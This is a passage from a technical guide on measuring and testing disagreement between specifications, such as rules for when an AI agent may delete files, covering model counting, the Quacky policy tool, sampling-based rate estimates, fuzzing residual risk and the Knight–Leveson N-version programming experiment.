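A decision about one case may not hold for its whole group. Suppose the owner of the file-deletion rules decides from case 9 that A should not permit the deletion of an old spreadsheet. The same pair of verdicts may also cover temporary files left by another program, which the owner would be happy to have deleted. So it is worth showing the owner the cases that differ most from one another before applying a decision to the whole group.

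## How large is the region where the specifications disagree?

Knowing the size of each group of disagreements helps a team decide which to settle first. The size depends on what the team measures. Rules A and B for deleting files disagree in four of the 12 possible cases, or 33%, but this count treats the cases as equally common.

Suppose a team's logs contain these figures for the deletions its agent attempts:

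- The file is inside the working directory in 95% of them.
- The agent created the file in 60%.
- The user has given no approval in 90%, only an old approval in 4%, and an approval in this session in 6%.

If these facts are independent, the probability of each case is a product:

| Case | Who permits the deletion | Inside or outside × creator × approval | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | only B | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.90 | 0.0270 |
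| 5 | only A | 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 9 | only A | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.90 | 0.3420 |
| 13 | only A | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.04 | 0.0152 |
| Total | | | 0.3850 |

The rules disagree about 38.5% of attempted deletions. Most of these are case 9, an unapproved deletion of an old file in the working directory, which accounts for 34.2% of all attempted deletions. Case 5 occurs once in 1,250 deletions.

These results can change a lot depending on how people use the agent. If the agent had created 99% of the files instead of 60%, the total would fall to about 5.4%, and most of the disagreements would be cases that only B permits. The independence assumption also affects the total. If the agent's own files are always in the working directory, case 3 never happens, and the same overall percentages give a total of 33.1%.

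The logs also depend on the rule in force when the team collected them. An agent that keeps running into rule B may stop trying to delete old files. Case 9 would then look rare in the logs but become common after a switch to rule A.

### Counting solutions without listing them

Model counting means calculating how many solutions a formula has. Counting the solutions of "A and not B" and of "B and not A" gives the size of the disagreement region in each direction.

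*On Top-Down Pseudo-Boolean Model Counting* (2025) describes exact counters that set one fact at a time and add the counts for its two values. When the rest of the formula splits into parts that share no facts, the counters count each part separately and multiply the results.

For "A and not B" in the file-deletion example, C and S must be false. If the file is inside the working directory, P can be true or false, which gives two solutions. If the file is outside, P must be true, which gives one. The three solutions are cases 5, 9 and 13. Suppose both rules also permit deletions only when the disk is almost full or a clean-up is running. Those two facts have three acceptable combinations and don't interact with the other four, so the counter multiplies three by three to get nine solutions.

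Counting can be much harder than finding a single solution. According to *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024), it is #P-complete, which means that it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. Many tools therefore settle for an approximate count:

1. Add a random condition that about half of the solutions satisfy, such as "an even number of facts 2, 5 and 9 are true".
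2. Keep adding such conditions until few enough solutions remain to list them.
3. Double the number of remaining solutions once for each condition added.
4. Repeat with new random conditions and take the median of the results.

If 50 solutions remain after 20 conditions, for example, the estimate is 50 × 2²⁰, or about 52 million. With N as the true count and c as the estimate, the method guarantees that:

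P(N/(1 + ε) ≤ c ≤ (1 + ε)N) ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses the tolerance ε and the permitted chance of failure δ. Shaw and Meel (2025), in *Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains*, set ε to 0.8 and δ to 0.2. If the true count is 1,000, the estimate then falls between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time.

Their tool, pact, works with formulas that mix whole numbers and continuous quantities, such as rules about speeds and distances. With an hour for each formula, it finished 456 of 3,119 test formulas, while the best earlier tool finished 83. On 64 formulas with known counts, its average error was 3% and its largest was 26%, far better than the guarantee. But most of those formulas had only 100 to 500 solutions, so the test is weaker evidence of its accuracy on large counts. The low completion rate is a bigger limitation for anyone comparing complicated rules.

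Sampling-based counters often handle larger formulas, but according to *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026), they offer either no guarantee or a one-sided guarantee that can be arbitrarily loose.

### Quacky

Access policies for cloud services contain text, such as file names, so measuring how much two policies disagree requires counting strings. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, built a tool called Quacky that translates "A and not B" into a formula. A counter turns the formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the matching requests. Each accepted request corresponds to a path through the automaton, so the tool can count the requests up to a chosen length by counting paths, without listing them. It does the same for "B and not A".

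Listing the solutions with an ordinary solver is far slower than counting them. On one small policy, the solver Z3 found about 3,200 requests in 20 minutes, while Quacky counted all 34 million in under a second. On two smaller versions of the problem, Z3 finished, and its counts, 4 and 516, matched Quacky's.

Counting requests for 41 real policies took an average of 10 seconds for EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, and less than a second for its storage and account services. Comparing policies with altered copies took between 0.7 seconds and nearly three minutes on average, depending on the policy. Vatsa and colleagues later used Quacky in PolicySummarizer, the tool from the previous section that describes differences with patterns. The analysis timed out on 26 of 546 pairs, each with an original policy and an altered copy. The copy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less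 permissive in 48, equivalent in 126 and incomparable in 44.

A correct count can still mislead if the formula leaves out a domain assumption. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests allowed by two storage roles in Microsoft's Azure cloud, "owner" and "contributor". The owner role seemed to allow about 2¹⁵³³ times as many requests as the contributor role when the formula left out which actions apply to which kinds of resource, but about 2.2 times as many when it included this information.

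Later the same year, *Quacky* (Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues, 2022) added policies from Google's cloud. It compared a role that can create stored files with one that can view them. The roles allowed no requests in common, and the viewing role allowed twice as many as the creating role. That ratio is little help in choosing between them, because writing a file and reading one carry different risks.

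Some researchers use Quacky only to find which of two policies is more permissive, not by how much. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025) had GPT-4 write 47 policies from loose descriptions and compared them with the originals. Most pairs were incomparable, meaning each policy allowed requests that the other denied. Without a count of those requests in each direction, a reader can't tell whether a pair differs over one file or millions.

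### Why the longest names dominate a count

A wildcard such as "foo\*" matches infinitely many names, so a counter needs a maximum length. The choice of maximum can matter more than the policy. In the small example above, the policy allows two actions on a file called "bar" and on any file whose name starts with "foo". Each further character can take 256 values, so if the wildcard may match up to n characters, the number of allowed requests is:

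2 × (1 + 1 + 256 + 256² + … + 256ⁿ)

| Longest text the wildcard may match | Allowed requests |
|---|---|
| 0 characters | 4 |
| 1 | 516 |
| 2 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 34 million |
| 4 | 8.6 billion |
| 5 | 2.2 trillion |

Each extra character multiplies the count by roughly 256, and more than 99% of the requests in the last row involve names of the maximum length. Real files with such names may not exist.

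The maximum length can even change which specification's part of the region looks larger. Suppose only A lets an agent read files whose names start with "foo", and only B lets it read a list of one million other files. If the wildcard can match up to two characters, A's part contains 65,793 files and B's looks about 15 times as large. Raising the limit to three characters increases A's part to 16.8 million files, so it looks about 17 times as large as B's.

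A percentage has the same problem. In another of Eiers and colleagues' examples, names have at most 20 characters from a set of 66. A policy that allows access to everything in one storage folder covers about 10²⁰ of the 2.5 × 10³⁶ possible names. A random name will almost certainly fall outside the folder, even if the company keeps all its files there.

Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that the length limit is a weakness. They used 100 characters for Amazon's policies and 250 for Microsoft's and Google's, which covered the names in their data. The limit also affects tools that act on the count. *Quantitative Policy Repair for Access Control on the Cloud* (Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan, 2023) describes a tool that tightens a policy until it allows no more than a chosen number of requests, while still allowing a required list of requests. If the maximum name length changes, meeting the same target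 can require a much stricter policy.

If the team knows which files exist, it can avoid the problem by adding a list of them to the formula, as Eiers and colleagues suggest. The count is then the number of real files on which the policies disagree.

### Distances between rules about behaviour over time

Rules about continuous behaviour often have infinitely many distinguishing situations, so we can't count them. *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (Madsen et al., 2018) proposes two distances between formulas in signal temporal logic, the language for rules over time from the section on guided search.

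The Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance measures how far apart two rules can get. For each recording of behaviour that one rule permits, find the smallest change that would make the other rule permit it too. The distance is the largest such change, checking both directions. If X and Y are the sets of recordings that the two rules permit, and d(x, y) is the distance between two recordings:

d_H(X, Y) = max( sup over x of inf over y of d(x, y), sup over y of inf over x of d(x, y) )

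("Sup" and "inf" mean the largest and smallest values, or the limits that the values approach.)

The second distance is the volume of the symmetric difference, the set of recordings that exactly one of the rules permits.

Take the rule that a self-driving car must always stay at least 30 metres behind the vehicle in front. To keep the example small, each recording has two moments, and the gap at each can be anything from 0 to 100 metres. The distance between two recordings is the larger of the differences at the two moments. The table compares the rule with three revisions:

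| Revision | Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance | Share of recordings that exactly one rule permits |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces the minimum to 25 metres | 5 metres | 7.25% |
| Also permits gaps under 1 metre at both moments, for parking | 30 metres | 0.01% |
| Also forbids gaps between 59 and 61 metres | 1 metre | 2.76% |

The first distance does not depend on how many recordings differ, so the parking exception has the largest first distance in the table even though it affects one recording in 10,000. The same exception scores close to zero on the second distance, which does not measure how serious a difference is. Yet the exception would let a car follow another at half a metre on a motorway.

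Neither distance accounts for how often a behaviour occurs. If most cars keep a gap of 60 metres, the third revision affects most of the traffic, but it is smaller than the first by both distances. Both distances are also symmetric, so they don't show which rule is more permissive.

The volume also depends on the length of the recording. With 60 moments instead of two, the 25-metre revision differs from the original on only about three recordings in 100 million, because a random sequence of 60 gaps almost always includes one that both rules forbid, but the Pompeiu–Hausdorff distance is still 5 metres.

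### Estimating the rate from a sample

If the team wants to know how often two specifications will disagree in practice, it can draw situations at random from real use, get both verdicts on each and calculate the share that differ. Nicol and Sanders (2012), in *Quantitative Assessment of Access Control Compliance*, proposed a similar use of sampling to estimate how well a system follows its access policy. If k of n independent situations diverge, the estimate and its approximate 95% confidence interval are:

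p̂ = k/n, with the interval p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The specifications diverged in 378 of 1,000 attempted deletions, which gives an estimate of 37.8% with an interval from 34.8% to 40.8%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many attempted deletions.

This formula works badly for rare disagreements. With three divergences in 1,000, its lower limit is negative. The Wilson interval suits small counts better and runs from 0.10% to 0.88% here. A sample with no divergences needs different treatment, which the next section covers. If a language model gives the verdicts, the estimate also needs the correction for judge error described earlier.

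The situations have to be independent too. If an agent deletes 500 old files in one clean-up, those deletions are closer to one observation than to 500. Sampling one deletion from each session avoids this, but the result is then a rate per session.

Importance sampling reduces the work when the disagreements of interest are rare. The team draws some situations more often than they occur in practice, then gives each one a weight to compensate. If p(s) is the probability of situation s in deployment and q(s) its probability in the sample, the weight is p(s)/q(s), and the estimated disagreement rate is:

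(1/n) × the sum of p(s)/q(s) over the sampled situations that diverge

Suppose the team draws 1,200 deletions by choosing among the 12 possible cases with equal probability, and each case comes up exactly 100 times. The unweighted divergence rate is 400 in 1,200, or 33.3%. The weights, which are the deployment probabilities multiplied by 12, correct it:

| Case | Draws | Weight | Weighted total |
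|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.3240 | 32.40 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.0096 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 100 | 4.1040 | 410.40 |
| 13 | 100 | 0.1824 | 18.24 |
| Total | 400 | | 462.00 |

Dividing 462 by 1,200 gives 0.385, the same as the direct calculation.

This saves work only for some questions. Estimating the rate of case 5 to a given precision takes less than a hundredth as many samples with equal draws as with draws from ordinary use. Estimating the overall rate takes about five times as many, because case 9 supplies most of the total and equal draws include fewer examples of it. The method also fails if a situation where the rules disagree can never be drawn, because weighting can't correct for cases missing from the sample.

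### Why a search's success rate isn't the deployment rate

The percentage of disagreements that a search finds depends on how good the search is at finding them, so it does not estimate how often the specifications disagree. In the driving study by Rempe and colleagues, for example, the crash rate in the altered scenes measures how good the search was at causing crashes, not how often the planner would crash on the road.

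A guided search chooses each input based on which earlier inputs came close to a disagreement. Once it finds a disagreement, it can produce thousands more by changing details that don't affect the disagreement, so its divergence rate depends on when the search is stopped.

Language-model generators have a similar bias. If a model is asked for scenarios where two texts disagree, and 70% of the scenarios it writes qualify, the model is good at following instructions, but the texts may still agree about nearly everything that happens in practice. Asking for realistic scenarios doesn't fix this, because a realistic scenario can still be rare.

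Importance sampling could in principle correct for the bias, but it requires both the probability that each scenario will happen and the probability that the model would write it. Nobody knows the first for a particular story about an email agent, and the second is hard to calculate.

A rougher correction is to sort the scenarios into categories and use the logs to find out how common each category is. Suppose 90% of the generated email scenarios involve sensitive personal messages and 80% of those diverge, while 10% of the routine ones diverge. The unweighted rate is 73%. If only 2% of real emails are sensitive, the weighted rate is:

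0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.4%

This estimate is probably still too high, because the model also chose unusual cases within each category. A random sample of real emails is better when the team can get one.

### Weighting by severity

A rare disagreement can matter more than a common one. If p(s) is the probability of a situation and h(s) the harm that follows from the wrong verdict, the expected harm from the disagreement region D is:

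the sum of p(s) × h(s) over all s in D

In the file-deletion example, about 3,420 of every 10,000 attempted deletions fall under case 9. Suppose that B has the right verdict, and that one in 1,000 of these files is the user's only copy. Restoring a file from a backup takes a minute, and recreating a lost one takes 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks. Restoring the files with backups then takes about 3,417 minutes, while recreating the three or four without backups takes about 17,100. Deleting the files without backups therefore does five times as much harm as deleting the others, even though they make up 0.03% of attempted deletions and the others make up 34%.

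The team can rank the two regions without a precise figure for the harm. The rare region matters more as long as losing an only copy is at least 1,000 times as bad as restoring a file, and people can often judge whether it is.

Counts of requests can hide a severe disagreement. In December 2021, Amazon changed the policy that governs what its support systems may do in customers' accounts. By mistake, the new version included GetObject, the action that reads the contents of stored files. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that simplified versions of the policy allow, for names of up to 100 characters:

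| Version | Actions | Allowed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ |
| With the mistake | 47 | 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ |
| Corrected | 46 | 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ |

They state that GetObject raises the count by almost an order of magnitude, but in these figures it accounts for only a fifth of the requests. The other new actions account for nearly all the rest, and the corrected policy keeps them. The totals alone therefore show a huge change from the original version to the corrected one and a small change between the faulty version and the corrected one. People who knew what GetObject does raised the alarm after a bot had published the change.

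The two directions of disagreement do different kinds of harm, so their totals should stay separate. Subtracting one from the other could hide two serious problems. If an attacker can cause a situation, it is safer to assume that it will happen than to weight it by its frequency in the logs. Some teams may decide that certain disagreements, such as one over revealing passwords, need fixing no matter how rarely they occur.

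## What follows when a search finds no disagreement?

When a search finds no disagreement, the specifications may agree, or the search may have missed the situations where they differ. The strength of the evidence for agreement depends on the search method.

### When a solver finds no solution

A solver's proof that two specifications are equivalent applies to the rules themselves only if the formulas translate the rules correctly, the terms mean the same in both specifications, and the domain assumptions hold. For example, the earlier proof that rule A and its revision R permit the same deletions depends on the software recording every approval in this session as an approval.

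Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice. Suppose a team assumes that the agent's files are always in the working directory, then limits the search to files that the agent created elsewhere. No situation satisfies both conditions, so the solver will report that any two rules are equivalent. The team can catch this by having the solver look for a situation that satisfies both conditions, without including the rules.

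A bounded search, such as one with Margrave's default limit of six objects, proves nothing beyond its bound.

### No divergence in a random sample

Random testing can't prove equivalence, but it can show that disagreements are rare. The 95% upper limit on the probability p of a divergence is the value at which n independent inputs would all miss only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

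When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. After 10,000 inputs without a divergence, the limit is 0.03%. If the true probability were higher, more than 95% of such samples would have contained at least one divergence. An agent that attempts a million deletions a month could still meet up to about 300 divergences in that month. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million inputs without a divergence.

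The limit also rises if the judge misses real differences. With a judge that detects 90% of them, it becomes 3/(0.9n), or about 3.3 in 10,000.

The limit applies only to the distribution that produced the sample. Suppose two rules disagree only in case 13, where an old file in the working directory has an old approval. The generator from the section on random inputs, which picked folders, files and approvals independently, produced this case once in 10 million draws. A run of 10,000 draws would almost certainly find no disagreement, and the limit of 0.03% would be correct for that generator. But case 13 made up 1.5% of deletions in the team's logs, about 50 times the limit.

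### Searches that learn from earlier inputs

The 3/n limit assumes that every input has the same chance of exposing a divergence, which isn't true of a guided search. Suppose the chance is one in a million for the first 9,900 inputs, then rises to 1% when the search reaches a more promising area. The search will still find nothing in its first 10,000 inputs about 36% of the time. The formula would then give a limit of 0.03%, even though the next input has a 1% chance of exposing a divergence.

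Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed estimating something else, which is the chance that the next input triggers new behaviour. He compares a fuzzer to an ecologist surveying a rain forest. Each input is a captured animal, and its species is the behaviour it triggers, such as the path it takes through the program. If f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs, the Good–Turing estimate is:

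chance that the next input shows a new species ≈ f₁/n

If any one input in the sample had been drawn last, its behaviour would have been new only if no other input had triggered it. The share of inputs whose behaviour appeared only once therefore indicates how likely the next input is to trigger a new behaviour.

For two specifications, a species could be the pair of verdicts together with the clauses that decided them. Suppose 10,000 inputs produce 40 such combinations and no divergence, and six of the combinations appear only once. The estimated chance that the next input produces a new combination is 6/10,000, or 0.06%. The first disagreement would have to be a new combination, so it can't be more likely than that. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to errors in programs. If the inputs are independent, the 3/n limit is tighter here, at 0.03%, and the 0.06%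 estimate has no stated confidence level. But the estimate helps in deciding whether to continue, because many combinations seen only once mean the search is still finding new behaviour.

The estimate assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Böhme nevertheless tried it on AFL, a guided fuzzer, using six programs and 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and reported reasonably small errors. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that estimators made for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who relies on them may stop a search that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

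Lee and Böhme (2025) showed in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that the original estimate can also be much too high for unguided fuzzing, because one input can reach many new parts of a program at once. In their example, the hundredth input enters a rarely used section, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They count the inputs that reach at least one such element, which gives three in 100, or 3%.

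This change cut the median error to a fifth of its previous value on eight real programs. Lee and Böhme found that the new estimates were still roughly 40 to 350 times as high as the chance of finding an actual bug, partly because most new code contains no bug. In guided fuzzing, one earlier estimator was at least 100 times too low for every program, while an adapted version of the new one was about 33 times too high on average, which is the more cautious kind of error.

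Even a perfect estimate of this kind would describe the fuzzer's inputs rather than real use. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply the same ratio to reports from a program's users. The result, which they call a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, it was at least as high as the true value in only 57% of runs.

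*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) is more sceptical and argues that fuzzing gives little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities it hasn't found. One reason is that it's often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, which matters less for specifications that record their deciding clauses. The other is that the inputs aren't independent, which is true of any guided search. The simplest solution is to use a guided search to look for disagreements and a separate random sample of real situations to calculate the 3/n limit.

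### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Two specifications can agree everywhere and both be wrong. N-version programming, the voting method from the section on random inputs, has a similar weakness, because its promised reliability depends on independently written versions also failing independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one requirements document for a simple anti-missile system, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program.

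The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of the tests. At the observed failure rates, independence would have produced about 126 tests on which more than one program failed. There were 1,255:

| Programs that failed on the same test | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

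The total is about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. At least two overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the requirements document.

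Two programs that fail on the same input may give different wrong answers, so comparing them may still expose the failure. But if two specifications can only permit or forbid an action, they give the same verdict whenever both are wrong about a case, so comparing them can't expose the error.

However, programs that share a mistake often fail on only some of the same tests. The mistake about straight lines made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37 of the same tests, so comparing the two could expose the mistake on the other 194. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Susan Brilliant of testing by comparison, which reports that mistakes with identical effects were very rare in the 27 programs and that partial overlap was much more common. Comparing versions can therefore find many shared mistakes, but never one that affects every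 version in the same way.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students blamed the result on how the student programmers had worked. They objected that the programs were small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the development process was too casual. They also pointed to a later six-program experiment at UCLA, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

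Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the students had tested their programs before submitting them, and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement. The average failure rate was 0.07%, lower than in any UCLA experiment with a published rate. They also found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, did test for independence and also rejected it.

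The reply is convincing on the narrow claim that independent work doesn't guarantee independent failures. It doesn't show how strong the correlation would be in larger programs by professionals, and Knight and Leveson say that their result may not extend to other applications. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still describe the correlation of faults as debatable. (Lyu was one of the critics.)

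### Two drafts from the same source

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. A team could likewise have a model draft two sets of rules and treat their agreement as a check. But both drafts would come from the same training and probably the same text.

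Suppose the text says an agent may delete "temporary files". The owner means files the agent made for its own use, but both drafts allow it to delete anything in the temporary folder. Both therefore let the agent delete a report the user saved there, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

The studies in earlier sections give some evidence of such shared errors. In the audit of deny rules, people and models got many of the same restrictions wrong. The five OpenAI models failed the Model Spec together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, though contradictory rules may explain part of that. But the overlap varies, and in some pairs of language-model judges, the two judges rarely changed their verdicts on the same records.

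Using different models or people should help, but it doesn't guarantee that they won't share faults. All the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

The team also needs to check cases on which the specifications agree. It can draw these at random and ask the rules' owner for a verdict on each, without showing the specifications' result. If the owner's verdict matches that result in all of 300 cases, the 3/n limit on the rate of shared errors is 1%.

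### Planting differences to test the search

A team can find out what its search would miss by planting differences and counting how many it finds:

1. Make many copies of one specification, each with a single known change.
2. Confirm that each change alters the verdict in at least one possible situation.
3. Run the full search on each copy and the other specification, with the same settings and time limit as the original search.
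4. Count the planted differences that survive every check and appear in the final results.

Rule A and its revision R, which adds a clause about approvals in this session, are a convenient example because they are equivalent, so any difference must come from the change. The table shows four changes to R and the chance that 100 random deletions, drawn at the frequencies in the previous section, would reveal each one:

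| Change to R | Cases where the verdicts differ | Share of deletions | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the directory clause | 9 and 11 | 85.5% | almost 100% |
| Also permit deleting any file the agent created | 3 | 2.7% | 94% |
| Remove the clause that accepts any approval | 5 and 7 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Remove the clause about this session | none | 0% | 0% |

The last change fails step 2, so the team should leave it out of the count. The others show why an overall detection rate can mislead. A team that planted only changes like the first would conclude that 100 deletions are enough.

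The changes should therefore resemble the differences the team is worried about. They could include a weakened "must", a moved exception, a new default or a narrower definition, as well as the reverse of each, and the team should report results separately for each type. Mistakes from earlier versions of the rules are especially useful because people actually made them. If a language model generates the scenarios, someone else should choose the changes, since the model may choose only the kinds of difference that its scenarios would also test for.

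The missed changes also show which part of the search needs work. The generator may never have produced the right situation, the judge may have overlooked the difference, or a filter may have discarded the case as unrealistic.

The detection rate is an estimate. If the search finds 45 of 50 planted differences, the rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. Even if it finds all 50, it could still miss up to 6% of similar differences, based on the 3/n limit.

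A rough calculation shows how much the rate matters. Suppose the team thinks before the search that there is a 50% chance of a real difference of the planted kind. If the search would detect it 90% of the time and finds nothing, the remaining chance is:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

If there was a 50% chance that a disagreement existed, and the search would detect it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance only to 41%. The 30% and 41% figures apply only to disagreements that are about as hard to find as the ones planted to test the search.
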